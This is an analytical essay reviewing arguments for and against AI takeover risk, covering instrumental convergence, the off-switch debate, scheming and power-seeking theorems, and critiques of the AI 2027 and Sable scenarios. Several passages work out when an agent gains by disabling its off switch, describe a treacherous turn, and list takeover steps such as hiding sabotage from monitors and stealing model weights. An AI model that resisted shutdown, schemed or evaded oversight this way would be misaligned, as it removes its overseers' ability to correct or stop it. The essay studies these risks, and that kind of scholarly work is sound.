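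This is a good argument against anyone who thinks that a clever enough machine will automatically want to rule, but the main scenario authors don't think that. Pinker's view that goals are separate from intelligence is very close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Pinker infers from it that a machine need not want to dominate anyone, while Bostrom infers that intelligence alone will not make a machine want anything good. Yudkowsky also warned against anthropomorphism, in a 2008 chapter on AI and global risk. His example was the old science fiction magazine covers on which a monstrous alien carries off a woman in a torn dress, as if a creature with a different evolutionary history would find human women attractive. He meant the warning for optimists too, since someone who expects a clever machine to be kind may also be picturing a human.

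The orangutan example can also support the other side. Orangutans are critically endangered, largely because people have cleared their forests for timber and palm oil. The people who cleared the forests wanted the land and had no urge to dominate orangutans. A participant in a LessWrong discussion, *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, argues that even among animals, dominance is often a means to something else, such as the largest share of the food.

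The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro generalized the point in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), where a drive is a tendency that a goal-seeking system will have unless its designers counteract it. One of his examples is a computer whose only goal is to play chess well. It would play better with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity, and it could not play at all if someone turned it off, so it would have reason to seek both resources and to avoid being turned off. Bostrom extended the idea into instrumental convergence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual instrumental goals as self-preservation, resources, better thinking and protecting the system's final goal from change. The argument does not depend on evolved instincts, so the dominance objection does not rebut it.

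Pinker has a separate objection to this version, which is that it refutes itself. It requires people gifted enough to design an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and a machine that can rewire human brains but misunderstands a simple request. Pinker says that interpreting what a speaker means is part of intelligence. In September 2026 he still put the paperclip-maker first among the preposterous scenarios. He is right about understanding, and today's language models rarely take a request as literally as a genie in a fairy tale. But a fraudster understands what his victims want and cheats them anyway. Under Pinker's own distinction between thinking and wanting, a machine could likewise know what people meant and pursue something else.

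### The coffee argument

In 2019, LeCun posted his and Zador's article on Facebook, and several leading researchers argued about it in the comments. The transcript is titled *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, described a robot in a *Markov decision process*, a mathematical model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. The robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a human will switch it off, and it has a button that switches off the human. The robot's best plan then includes pressing the button, although nobody gave it hatred, ambition or a survival instinct.

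LeCun replied that the robot's motive to protect itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee. He thought people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. They would also have to be rather incompetent to have no way of adding safeguards later, as education and laws add to human motives. If the safeguards failed, people could attack the machine physically or build a second machine solely to neutralise it. Zador objected that killing people would expose the robot to retaliation, so it would rarely be the best plan, and that an all-powerful robot would have gentler options, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that pressing the button was the best plan in the model as he had defined it, and that a robot nobody could ever switch off was one of the outcomes he wanted to avoid.

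LeCun compared the worry to predicting deaths from cars without brakes, when nobody would be stupid enough to leave out the brakes. Russell thought companies already did something similar. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook used to maximise clicks but later stopped, and Russell took this as proof that capable people had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. LeCun considered the episode unremarkable, because people noticed the bad effects and changed the objective.

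Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, said the dispute was about whether people can handle the gap between a machine's objective and their own values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of fixing it, and that Russell would not be. By then the discussion was largely no longer about anthropomorphism. LeCun accepted that nobody can foresee all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, but the two sides still disagreed about whether people would correct a bad objective in time.

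Alex Turner, a researcher who has tried to prove when power is useful to an agent, found the exchange confused. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, he writes that the participants should have debated how likely it is that seeking power is the best plan, or that a system learns to seek it. Russell had shown that seeking power is the best plan in one model, which nobody could refute, and Zador was in effect asking how often the real world resembles that model.

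### When disabling the switch pays

A small example shows what the answer depends on. An agent scores 1 if it finishes a task and 0 if it does not. There is a 30 per cent chance that someone will switch it off first. Before it starts, it can disable the switch at a cost of *c* points. Its expected scores are:

- leaving the switch alone: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7
- disabling the switch: 1 − *c*

The AI gains by disabling its off switch if the penalty for doing so, *c*, is below 0.3 points. In Russell's model there is no penalty, so even the smallest chance of a shutdown justifies disabling the switch. LeCun's safeguards amount to raising *c*. A penalty of half a point would remove the motive in this example.

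The calculation can also include the retaliation Zador describes. Suppose that the attempt fails with probability *f*, and that people then certainly switch the agent off. The expected score from trying is 1 − *f* − *c*, so trying is worthwhile only if *f* + *c* is below 0.3. An agent with a 40 per cent chance of failure leaves the switch alone even if *c* is zero. But if it becomes more capable and its chance of failure drops to 5 per cent, trying raises its expected score when *c* is zero. This is a small-scale treacherous turn, in which the agent's goal has not changed and it behaved well earlier only because it was weak.

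Designers could instead give the agent points when people switch it off. If a shutdown scores *s*, leaving the switch alone scores 0.7 + 0.3*s* on average, and disabling it scores higher only if *c* is below 0.3 × (1 − *s*). With *s* at 0.5, that limit falls to 0.15. With *s* at 1, a shutdown scores as well as finishing, so disabling the switch never scores higher if *c* is above 0.

This works only if the values match closely. If finishing the task takes effort worth 0.1 points, the agent does better when people switch it off, so it has a reason to provoke them into doing so. If the designers set *s* a little too low, the agent still has some motive to resist. Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues examined schemes of this kind in *Corrigibility* (2015) and found none that met all their requirements.

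The example assumes that the agent picks the plan with the highest expected score, that it knows about the switch and can reach it, and that its score depends only on the task. It also assumes that the score still guides the agent's choices after training, when people use it. LeCun disputed this last assumption in the Facebook thread, saying that the AI systems of 2019 were optimised in advance and then carried out their task without regard to the objective. A network that earned points for finishing tasks during training may have come to pursue points or finished tasks, or it may pursue nothing and only have habits that happened to earn points.

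The agent's incentive to resist shutdown also depends on how much it can gain. Here it can gain at most 0.3 points, and if it were already 99 per cent sure of finishing, it could gain only 0.01. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible has no such limit, which helps explain why the stories tend to involve open-ended goals. In *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry therefore recommends goals that apply only while the system is running and always remain subject to further instructions. He also suggests setting the system's reward to zero if it resists shutdown. In the example, disabling the switch would then score 0 if somebody noticed, compared with 0.7 for leaving it alone. If the agent expected to escape notice often enough, disabling the switch would still give it the higher expected score.

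### From capable to goal-directed

The example begins with an agent that already has a goal. An argument from capability to takeover has to explain where the goal comes from, and why the agent would go much further than disabling a switch. It needs roughly these premises:

| Premise | Where critics dispute it |
|---|---|
| High intelligence does not guarantee good goals. | A superintelligence might recognise a bad goal and revise it. |
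| Very capable AI will consist of goal-directed agents. | Capability may not require goals, and companies could sell limited services. |
| Training will give these agents goals that their makers did not intend. | Nobody knows how often training does this. |
| Most such goals make power useful. | Power has costs and risks, which may outweigh its use. |
| The agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity. | A useful thing is not always worth pursuing to an extreme. |

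Some theorists hoped to show that consistent choices alone imply goals. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples will pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit they started with but less money. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose choices meet a few consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some numerical score, its *utility function*. A very capable AI would presumably avoid wasting resources on such cycles, so it would look as if it were maximising a utility function, which sounds like having a goal.

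Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, showed in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches is a perfect maximiser of a function that assigns 1 to the exact sequence of events in which it twitches as it does, and 0 to every other sequence. Consistency therefore rules out no behaviour unless one also assumes that the utility function concerns something simple in the outside world, such as money or paperclips, which is what the theorists wanted to prove. Shah still thought that people might well build goal-directed systems because they are useful, but that is a claim about engineering and commerce, which theorems about rational choice cannot establish.

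### Would a superintelligence correct its goals?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. When people say a superintelligent AI would escape human control, they mean *general intelligence*, an ability like a human's but greater in nearly every domain. When they say any level of intelligence can go with any goal, they mean *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find means to a given goal. Müller and Cannon compare this to the difference between a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, and a general, who may realise that it is better to lose this battle to win the war.

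Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. According to the takeover argument, it could work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but it apparently could never work out that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find this limit on its reasoning arbitrary. Because humans sometimes reflect on their goals and revise them, Müller and Cannon see no reason why a mind that surpasses humans in nearly everything could not do the same.

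The mathematician Olle Häggström replied the same year in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agrees that the machine could consider such thoughts but denies that it would act on them. A paperclip-maker that wonders whether to switch to protecting ecosystems needs some standard for comparing the two goals, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. Switching would usually produce fewer, so it keeps its goal. Häggström allows for odd exceptions. A stronger AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it found unless the paperclip-maker changed its goal, and promise to maintain 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it did. The paperclip-maker would accept because changing its goal would result in more paperclips.

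The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not simply see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine which changed its goal for that reason would never have been a pure paperclip-maker. That is true by definition, so it is not evidence about whether real systems will have a single fixed goal. Häggström suspects that humans revise their goals because they are unclear about their final goals, if they have any. A network trained on human writing might be just as unclear about its own. Häggström also accepts that the question would remain partly open if there were objective moral truths.

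Müller and Cannon do not show that intelligence must lead to good goals, because being able to question a goal is different from tending to replace it with a better one. The orthogonality thesis still stands as a claim about which minds are possible, but its defenders need other arguments or evidence to show which minds are likely.

### Which goals would training produce?

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists the common objection that nobody will pick an AI at random from the space of possible minds. Developers select an AI by training it, so the strength of this objection depends on how narrowly training selects.

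*Counting arguments* are one way to argue that training could give an AI goals of its own. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines scheming, in which a model behaves well in training only to gain power later. A model that wants to help people would score well in training, but so would a model with almost any other long-term goal, if it understood that good scores now would help it later. Many more possible goals lead to high scores in the second way than in the first, so training may well arrive at one of them. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent if developers use methods like today's to train goal-directed models sophisticated enough to scheme.

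Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot work. Of the possible networks that fit a given set of training examples, vastly more give nonsense on new examples than get them right. If each were equally likely, training would almost always produce a network that gives nonsense. In practice, training usually produces networks that handle new examples well, because it heavily favours some solutions over others. Belrose and Pope conclude that the number of possible bad goals is no evidence of how likely training is to produce one.

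They are right that counting is worthless without some idea of what training favours. But the success of ordinary networks does not prove their case, because a scheming model would also do well on new examples. It would behave differently from an honest model only when it saw a chance to gain by misbehaving, and developers' usual accuracy tests offer no such chance. Carlsmith's argument is also looser than strict counting. He argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. This is a reasonable ground for investigating, but it supports no particular probability, and Carlsmith's 25 per cent is his own judgement.

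### How much power would it seek?

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thinks that instrumental convergence follows almost directly from intelligence. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) reports his argument that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. In the same article, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replies that humans don't work this way. Someone asked for a cup of coffee, she says, doesn't start gathering all the world's resources to make sure that nobody can stop them. This is true, but people who fetch coffee care about many other things and would lose much of what they value by behaving that way. In the off-switch example, they have a high *c* and a score that covers far more than the coffee. Mitchell's example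 shows that intelligence is compatible with modest plans, but it leaves open whether an AI would have the same restraints.

Turner and his colleagues tried to replace such intuitions with theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). According to the online explainer *What are the power-seeking theorems?*, they define the power of a situation as the best total reward an agent could obtain from it, averaged over a wide range of possible reward functions. A situation gives an agent a lot of power if it is a good place to be, whatever the agent wants.

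Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads only to shutdown, and the right door lets the agent choose among three other outcomes. The reward for each outcome is drawn at random between 0 and 1. All four outcomes are equally likely to be the best, so the right door is the better choice for three-quarters of all possible rewards. With 99 outcomes on the right, it would be the better choice for 99 per cent. Turner's theorems extend this reasoning to longer sequences of choices with the right symmetries, where the best policy for most reward functions keeps more options open.

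The proof is sound, but its premises limit how far it applies to AI. Developers do not draw goals at random, and they may choose ones for which shutdown is a good outcome. The theorems also describe the best possible policy for a reward function, while a trained network follows whatever policy it has learned. Finally, keeping options open, as an employee does by not signing a long contract, is a much weaker tendency than seizing control.

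The philosopher David Thorstad has pressed the last of these objections hardest. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he raised five challenges to the leading theorems. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that the case for existential risk depends on a strong version of instrumental convergence, which neither the theorems nor the other leading defences establish. The strong version requires that agents pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity, not just that power would help with many goals.

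J. Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, reached a more mixed result in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He asked what a rational agent would tend to choose if its basic desires were picked at random. He found that it would tend to leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, and choose options that allow more choices later. He did not find a general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concluded that his results support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe only weakly at best.

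*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes a narrower case for concern, arguing that instrumental convergence predicts an agent's behaviour better if the agent could acquire absolute or nearly absolute power. A somewhat larger budget helps with some goals and may not be worth the effort for others, but the power to bring about almost any outcome would serve nearly every goal. So the theoretical case for power-seeking is strongest for a system that is already close to being able to take over, and much weaker for the systems people can study today.

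### What "wanting" predicts

Yudkowsky and Soares try to avoid part of this dispute by treating "wants" as a convenient word. They write that whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win is "between you and your dictionary", because it will beat you either way. The philosopher Justin Smith-Ruiu, writing in The Hinternet, calls this a retreat. He says enthusiasts used to predict that AI would develop malign intentions, and now insist that whether it has any doesn't matter. He argues that much of their case makes sense only if the machines do awaken, and that whether an AI is conscious, or really wants anything, matters for predicting what it will do.

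Stockfish shows that he has a point. Someone who assumes that the program wants to win can predict that it will defend its queen, but might also wrongly predict that it will try to stop its opponent from pulling the plug. As Boudry observes, no chess engine resists a shutdown just before it delivers checkmate. Stockfish's "goal" covers one game, or even one move, and does not include the computer it runs on. Müller and Cannon ask how Omohundro's chess machine would ever come to consider its electricity supply, when an actual chess program has information only about the board. A reader who is told that the program "wants" to win may assume that it would protect its power supply without seeing any argument for this.

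But a machine could be dangerous in ways Stockfish is not without being conscious. An unconscious system that had a model of its own hardware, kept the same objective across many situations and planned for interruptions would resist a shutdown if resisting scored well on that objective. Predicting whether a system would do this requires knowing how broad its goals are, how long they last and what it can represent. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore set aside the question of definitions, but they still have to show that future systems will have broad and lasting goals, and Stockfish is not evidence of that.

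Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist interviewed by Quanta Magazine, sets a higher standard for genuine wanting. He thinks an AI would care about its survival only if it had something like a living body, whose parts depend on one another and which would fall apart unless it kept maintaining itself. A language model's words have no effect on whether the model continues to exist. On this view, survival cannot begin as a subgoal, because a being that truly cares puts its own existence first. A robot with such a body might refuse your task because it was overheating. This may be a good account of caring, but the off-switch example doesn't involve caring. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, also treats AI systems as artefacts whose ends come from outside, but still thinks people will have to manage their instrumental goals.

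### Tools and agents

Many sceptics have hoped to avoid the problem by building AI as a tool. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then a co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave Google Maps as an example. It shows the driver a route, and the driver decides whether to follow it. Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, developed a fuller version in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to consist of many separate services, each with a limited task and budget. One might design chips, another translate documents and a third check the work of others. Together, he argued, they could do everything a superintelligence can do, including improving AI, without any single system having plans for the world.

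The usual objection is that customers will pay for agents. A tool that proposes each step and waits for approval is slower than a system that acts on its own, so competition would push companies towards agents even if both were technically possible. This was still speculation in 2019, when LeCun could say in the Facebook thread that "essentially no AI system today is autonomous", and that nobody had a good design for a machine that could invent new strategies to pursue an objective in the real world.

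Companies have since built such systems on purpose. Anthropic gave a model control of a computer's mouse and keyboard in October 2024, and OpenAI released Operator, an agent that ran errands on the web, in January 2025. Later agents write, run and correct software for hours after a single instruction. Developers train many of them by reinforcement learning on whole tasks and reward them for success, which is the scoring rule in the off-switch example. Sceptics can no longer rely on the prediction that nobody will have a reason to make AI more than a tool. Boudry's remark that language models respond only when someone queries them also fits a chatbot much better than an agent halfway through a long job.

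Part of Drexler's picture still holds up. Most commercial agents do a limited job for a particular user and then stop, and a company may run thousands of copies of one model on unrelated jobs. A system can plan skilfully within a job without having any aim that outlasts it. The arrival of agents is therefore evidence that capable AI will pursue goals, but much weaker evidence that those goals will be lasting and unintended. The protection that limited jobs provide also depends on customers asking for them. An agent that has to keep a business profitable never finishes, so LeCun's point that the robot loses its motive once the coffee arrives does not apply to it.

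## How capable must the AI in the stories be?

An AI with lasting goals that nobody intended would endanger humanity only if it could overcome people who tried to stop it. Critics say that takeover stories avoid this difficulty by making the AI godlike. James O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses technology "prophets" of presenting a God-like superintelligence as inevitable. Some people in the industry do talk this way. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes a warning from Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, about a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field", although there is no unit for measuring such a difference.

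A takeover might not require such a powerful AI, though. The stories consist of separate steps, some of which an ordinary criminal gang could manage.

### Is intelligence a single quantity?

Steven Pinker set out his objection in an essay that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022). Pinker defined intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". How intelligent a strategy is therefore depends on the goal, since a basketball strategy that is intelligent for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose. Pinker concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He expected "just better and better gadgets" rather than an all-purpose superintelligence, and saw no reason why the best self-driving car should also be a good babysitter.

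Aaronson admitted that he had no definition of superintelligence, but he thought he could describe an example. He imagined an AI that thinks exactly as Albert Einstein did but a thousand times faster, so that it does a year of Einstein's work in about nine hours. If it started with what physicists knew in 1904, it would find special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. Aaronson then added sped-up versions of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker himself, each able to consult thousands of copies of itself. He thought this group would quickly become the leading intellectual force on Earth, whatever people called it.

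Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein was a poor guide to quantum physics, and in the early 1950s he thought that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself. Pinker would not call a machine superintelligent for giving such advice in seconds. This is a fair warning that faster advice isn't necessarily better, but Aaronson had described a team, and different experts on a team can cover for one another's weaknesses.

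A month later, Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* relayed a harder question from the writer Sarah Constantin. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Pinker has defended *g* as a real and useful measure, so Constantin asked why a machine couldn't have much more of it than any human. Pinker answered that *g* is like a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars. A car with a powerful engine often has a good sound system too, but that correlation doesn't explain how engines work or how to build a "supervehicle". He added that if a very high IQ score were enough for superintelligence, it arrived in the 1970s, when a few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any person.

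He also compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, which we can imagine but can't produce by giving an athlete more steroids. Aaronson thought a nineteenth-century sceptic could have made the same objection to the computer, asking why a single device would play music, do difficult sums, store books and carry messages to friends.

In his 2026 open letter to Pinker, Alexander argues that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass humans. To support his claim that "intelligent" is meaningful here, he cites research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who compared language models' scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering. By Alexander's account, they found that a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variance. If so, the correlation between a typical test and the factor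 is about 0.9 (the square root of 0.8), so someone who knows that a model translates well can guess that it also programs well. Alexander adds that psychologists have found similar general factors in rats and primates.

The digit-recalling program from the 1970s shows that this pattern doesn't hold for all machines, since it excelled at one task and failed at everything else. Language models probably share a factor because developers train them all in much the same way, and adding more text and computing power raises most of their scores together. The finding supports Alexander's claim that the next model will probably be better at nearly everything, and counts against Pinker's expectation of separate gadgets. It doesn't show how far past humans the improvement will go. It also covers only skills that have benchmarks, and running a secret conspiracy in several countries at once isn't one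 of them.

Alexander accepts that today's models are much better at some things than at others, but he expects even their weak spots to pass human level eventually if progress continues. To people who think the scale of intelligence itself is nonsense, he offers a 2017 parody by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* "proves" that no machine can be larger than a human because size is not one quantity. A snake, for example, is long but not tall. Yet a cruise ship is obviously bigger than a person. Vague words can have clear extremes, so "superintelligence" is not meaningless. But knowing that an AI is superintelligent overall wouldn't tell us which particular tasks it could do.

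By September 2026, Pinker had conceded part of this. According to ITHome, he admits in an open letter that he underestimated how capable language models would become. But in the passage Alexander quotes, he still describes every intelligent system as good at some problems and not others, and as "inherently limited by knowledge about the world attainable only by observation and experimentation". That limit would apply even to a machine that beat humans at everything.

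### The pace of experiments

In his exchange with Aaronson, Pinker wrote that "speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold", because thinking faster does not make particle accelerators, space probes or clinical trials produce data any faster. He also argued that the number of possible theories grows so fast with their complexity that searching a thousand times faster hardly helps. Aaronson replied to this second point that his hypothetical machine already had Einstein's talent for finding promising theories before he sped it up, but the point about experiments is harder to answer.

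Its force depends on how much of the work is waiting. Suppose that experiments take up a fraction *w* of a project's time, and that an AI does the rest *s* times faster. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If thinking became a thousand times faster, a ten-year project that spends half its time on experiments would still take five years and about two days. If experiments took up only a tenth of the time, the same speedup would shorten the project to just over a year.

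A cleverer scientist can also reduce *w* by choosing better experiments, running many at once or getting more out of old data. Einstein could check general relativity against old measurements of Mercury's orbit. But testing whether the Sun's gravity bends starlight as he predicted had to wait for an eclipse in 1919.

So the limit varies a lot between fields. A mathematician needs no laboratory, and a programmer often finds out within seconds whether something works. Alexander's letter says that an unreleased OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Whether or not mathematicians confirm that result, mathematics is a field where an AI can work at its own speed. By contrast, a doctor who wants to know how a disease affects people after a month has to wait a month. A takeover story is therefore more believable when its fast steps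 are in software and its slow ones are in biology and manufacturing.

### Intelligence and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people who worry about superintelligence should focus on power, the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. Human brains have hardly changed in thousands of years, but better tools and institutions have made humans vastly more powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they think the fair comparison is between an AI and people who use AI. They expect that there are few tasks at which AI could far outperform trained people with good tools. They make two falsifiable predictions: that AI will not meaningfully outperform such people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

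They also argue that an AI gets power only when people give it some, and that people are slow to do so where mistakes could have serious consequences. The writer Richard Hanania mentions his related argument that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns in *pinker on alignment and intelligence*.

Alexander answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), written for the AI Futures Project. He sees no reason to think the best humans are near the limit of what is possible, and he thinks people have adopted AI much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor's account implies. Aaronson gives a biological reason for the first view. The width of the birth canal and the brain's energy use restricted the size of human brains, and our ancestors gained nothing from being good at algebraic number theory.

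This answers the claim that machines can't be much cleverer than people, but Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the answer and still ask how the machine turns cleverness into control. *AI 2027* gives one answer, in which Agent-5 has no army at first and gets one because officials find its advice useful. The disagreement is then about whether officials would hand over so much so quickly, which measuring the machine's intelligence can't settle.

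Holden Karnofsky, who had once hoped that developers would build AI only as a tool, gave a different reply in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He argued that a takeover might need no superintelligence at all, because numbers could do the same job. Training an AI takes far more computing than running it. Whoever trained the first human-level system could therefore use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. Round numbers show where such a figure comes from. If training took 10<sup>30</sup> operations over a year and each copy needed 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, the computers could run

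10<sup>30</sup> / (10<sup>14</sup> × 3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup>) ≈ 320 million

copies for a year, since a year has about 3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds. If beings with human skills and a population on that scale wanted to disempower humanity, Karnofsky thought, humanity would be in serious trouble even if none of them was a genius.

*AI 2027* uses the same idea. Its 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think at fifty times human speed, equivalent to about 15 million people who never sleep. Karnofsky's argument removes most of the need for godlike competence, but it adds other requirements. The copies have to work together against humans, which might be easy for many copies of one model, though they would also share its blind spots. They have to keep running on computers that belong to people who can cut the power. An AI that escaped, like Sable, would leave most of the hardware behind and could run only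 as many copies as it could pay for. Even hundreds of millions of copies would still need people or robots to do laboratory and factory work.

### Checking a single step

Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes Pinker as saying that people who fear extinction build a chain of reasoning by "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* more usefully calls on people to examine the actual pathways to catastrophe and the assumptions behind them.

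The best example of such a check concerns a scenario that has embarrassed even sympathetic readers. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Scott Aaronson says he is not fully on board with Yudkowsky's scenario, in which self-replicating nanobots turn everyone to goo. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky called these machines "diamondoid bacteria". They would be made of diamond-like material and would kill everyone at once.

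In 2023, a physicist who blogs as titotal investigated how close anyone was to making "diamondoid bacteria" and found that Yudkowsky had coined the term. The research behind the idea goes back to Eric Drexler, who had proposed building diamond-like structures by placing atoms one at a time. titotal found simulations of the tools for doing this, but no experiment in which anyone had built such a structure. A British group funded to try had run into trouble with the tip of the microscope that was supposed to place the atoms.

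titotal then asked how much a very intelligent AI could speed this up. It could not simply calculate the answer, because exact quantum calculations become impossibly long for anything larger than a small molecule, and the approximations have to be checked in a laboratory. titotal concluded that an AI was very unlikely to develop the technology in secret within a few months. This doesn't show that diamondoid machines are impossible, or that an AI has no other way to kill people. It does show that Yudkowsky was wrong to use them as though a superintelligence could obviously have them on demand.

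titotal had physics to rely on. The sceptical talk Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016) recalls that the physicists at Los Alamos worked out beforehand that an atomic bomb would not set the atmosphere on fire. They could trust the answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. No comparable theory predicts whether a government will follow an AI's advice, so checks of the political steps have to be much rougher.

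### The steps of two stories

The next table applies this kind of check to *AI 2027* and the Sable story. "Present" means systems have already done something similar, "human-level" means enough capable people could do it given enough time, and "far superhuman" means no human organisation could do it. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Step | Ability needed | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| **AI 2027:** hide sabotage of safety research | Human-level, with good knowledge of the monitoring | Older models, probes of internal activity, whistleblowers |
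| Do years of AI research in months | Human-level, in very many fast copies | Supply of chips, time needed for training runs |
| Become indispensable to officials | Present to human-level | Rival advisers, voters, officials who refuse |
| Build a million robots a month by the end of 2028 | Human-level engineering at a superhuman pace | Mines, machine tools, electricity, building time |
| Kill almost everyone without warning | Far superhuman if defences work, less if the AI runs them | Need for tests on people, disease detection, other armed groups |
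| **Sable:** think forbidden thoughts unnoticed | Present to human-level | Better monitoring of the model's reasoning |
| Steal its own weights and rent computers | Present to human-level | Security staff, payment records, size of the files |
| Design a plague with precise delayed effects | Far superhuman | Need to watch infected people for weeks |
| Become superintelligent and keep the same goals | Far superhuman | An unsolved research problem |

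The early steps in both stories need the least ability. Spies steal secrets, employees hide bad work and lobbyists win over officials, all without superintelligence. The critics' charge fits the later steps much better.

The plague is the part of the Sable story that it fits worst. Sable is not yet superintelligent when it releases its virus, yet the cancers appear a month later, as it planned. Nobody could be confident of such a delayed effect without watching infected people for at least a month, and Sable would have to do so without alerting any doctors. But Yudkowsky and Soares need very little of this precision, because a cruder disaster might also make humanity hand over computing power. A defender who replaces the virus with something easier makes the story more plausible, but then has to show that frightened people would still turn to AI for help.

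Existing industry has the capacity to make the million robots a month described in *AI 2027*. The world makes about 90 million motor vehicles a year, or 7.5 million a month, and each contains far more metal than a humanoid robot. The speed of the build-up is doubtful. When the United States converted its car industry to war production, Ford started building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 and did not reach its peak of about one bomber an hour until 1944. The build-up in *AI 2027* is larger and takes less time. Agent-5 could save months on design and planning, and the special economic zones remove legal delays, but concrete still has to set, and machine tools have to be built before anyone can use them. If the build-up took five years instead of one, the story could still end the same way, though people would have four more years to notice what was happening.

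### When the defenders have AI too

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, concentrates on the final step. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he objects that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everybody else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly the same. Yet the scenario also includes cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029. Pinker's rejoinder of November 2026 addresses the same sequence, quoting the story's promise of "cures for most diseases, an end to poverty", which comes just before the extermination.

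Buterin offers rough estimates of how far better defences could slow disease. Cleaner indoor air might reduce the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, devices that immediately alerted people to an infection by another factor of 3, and modestly stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would reduce spread by a factor of 18. A person with measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. An 18-fold reduction would bring that down to one or fewer, so even a measles outbreak could not grow. These factors are guesses, and they would differ for a disease designed to defeat the defences. But the technologies are already in development, and a civilisation able to cover the prairies with factories in months could presumably also install defences such as air filters quickly.

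The defences don't have to be perfect either. An AI that already has a comfortable position may not attack if there is a good chance that the attack would fail even partly. In the off-switch example, imperfect defences can still raise *f*, the probability that the attempt fails.

Buterin makes the same argument about software and persuasion. If developers have AIs that are superhumanly good at finding bugs, they can find the flaws in a program before they release it. *AI 2027* imagines a hundred million copies of a superintelligent AI, and he says that if they cannot write secure code for critical systems, superintelligence is much weaker than the story supposes. He would protect people from a superhuman persuader by giving each of them a loyal, slightly less capable AI to check what they are told.

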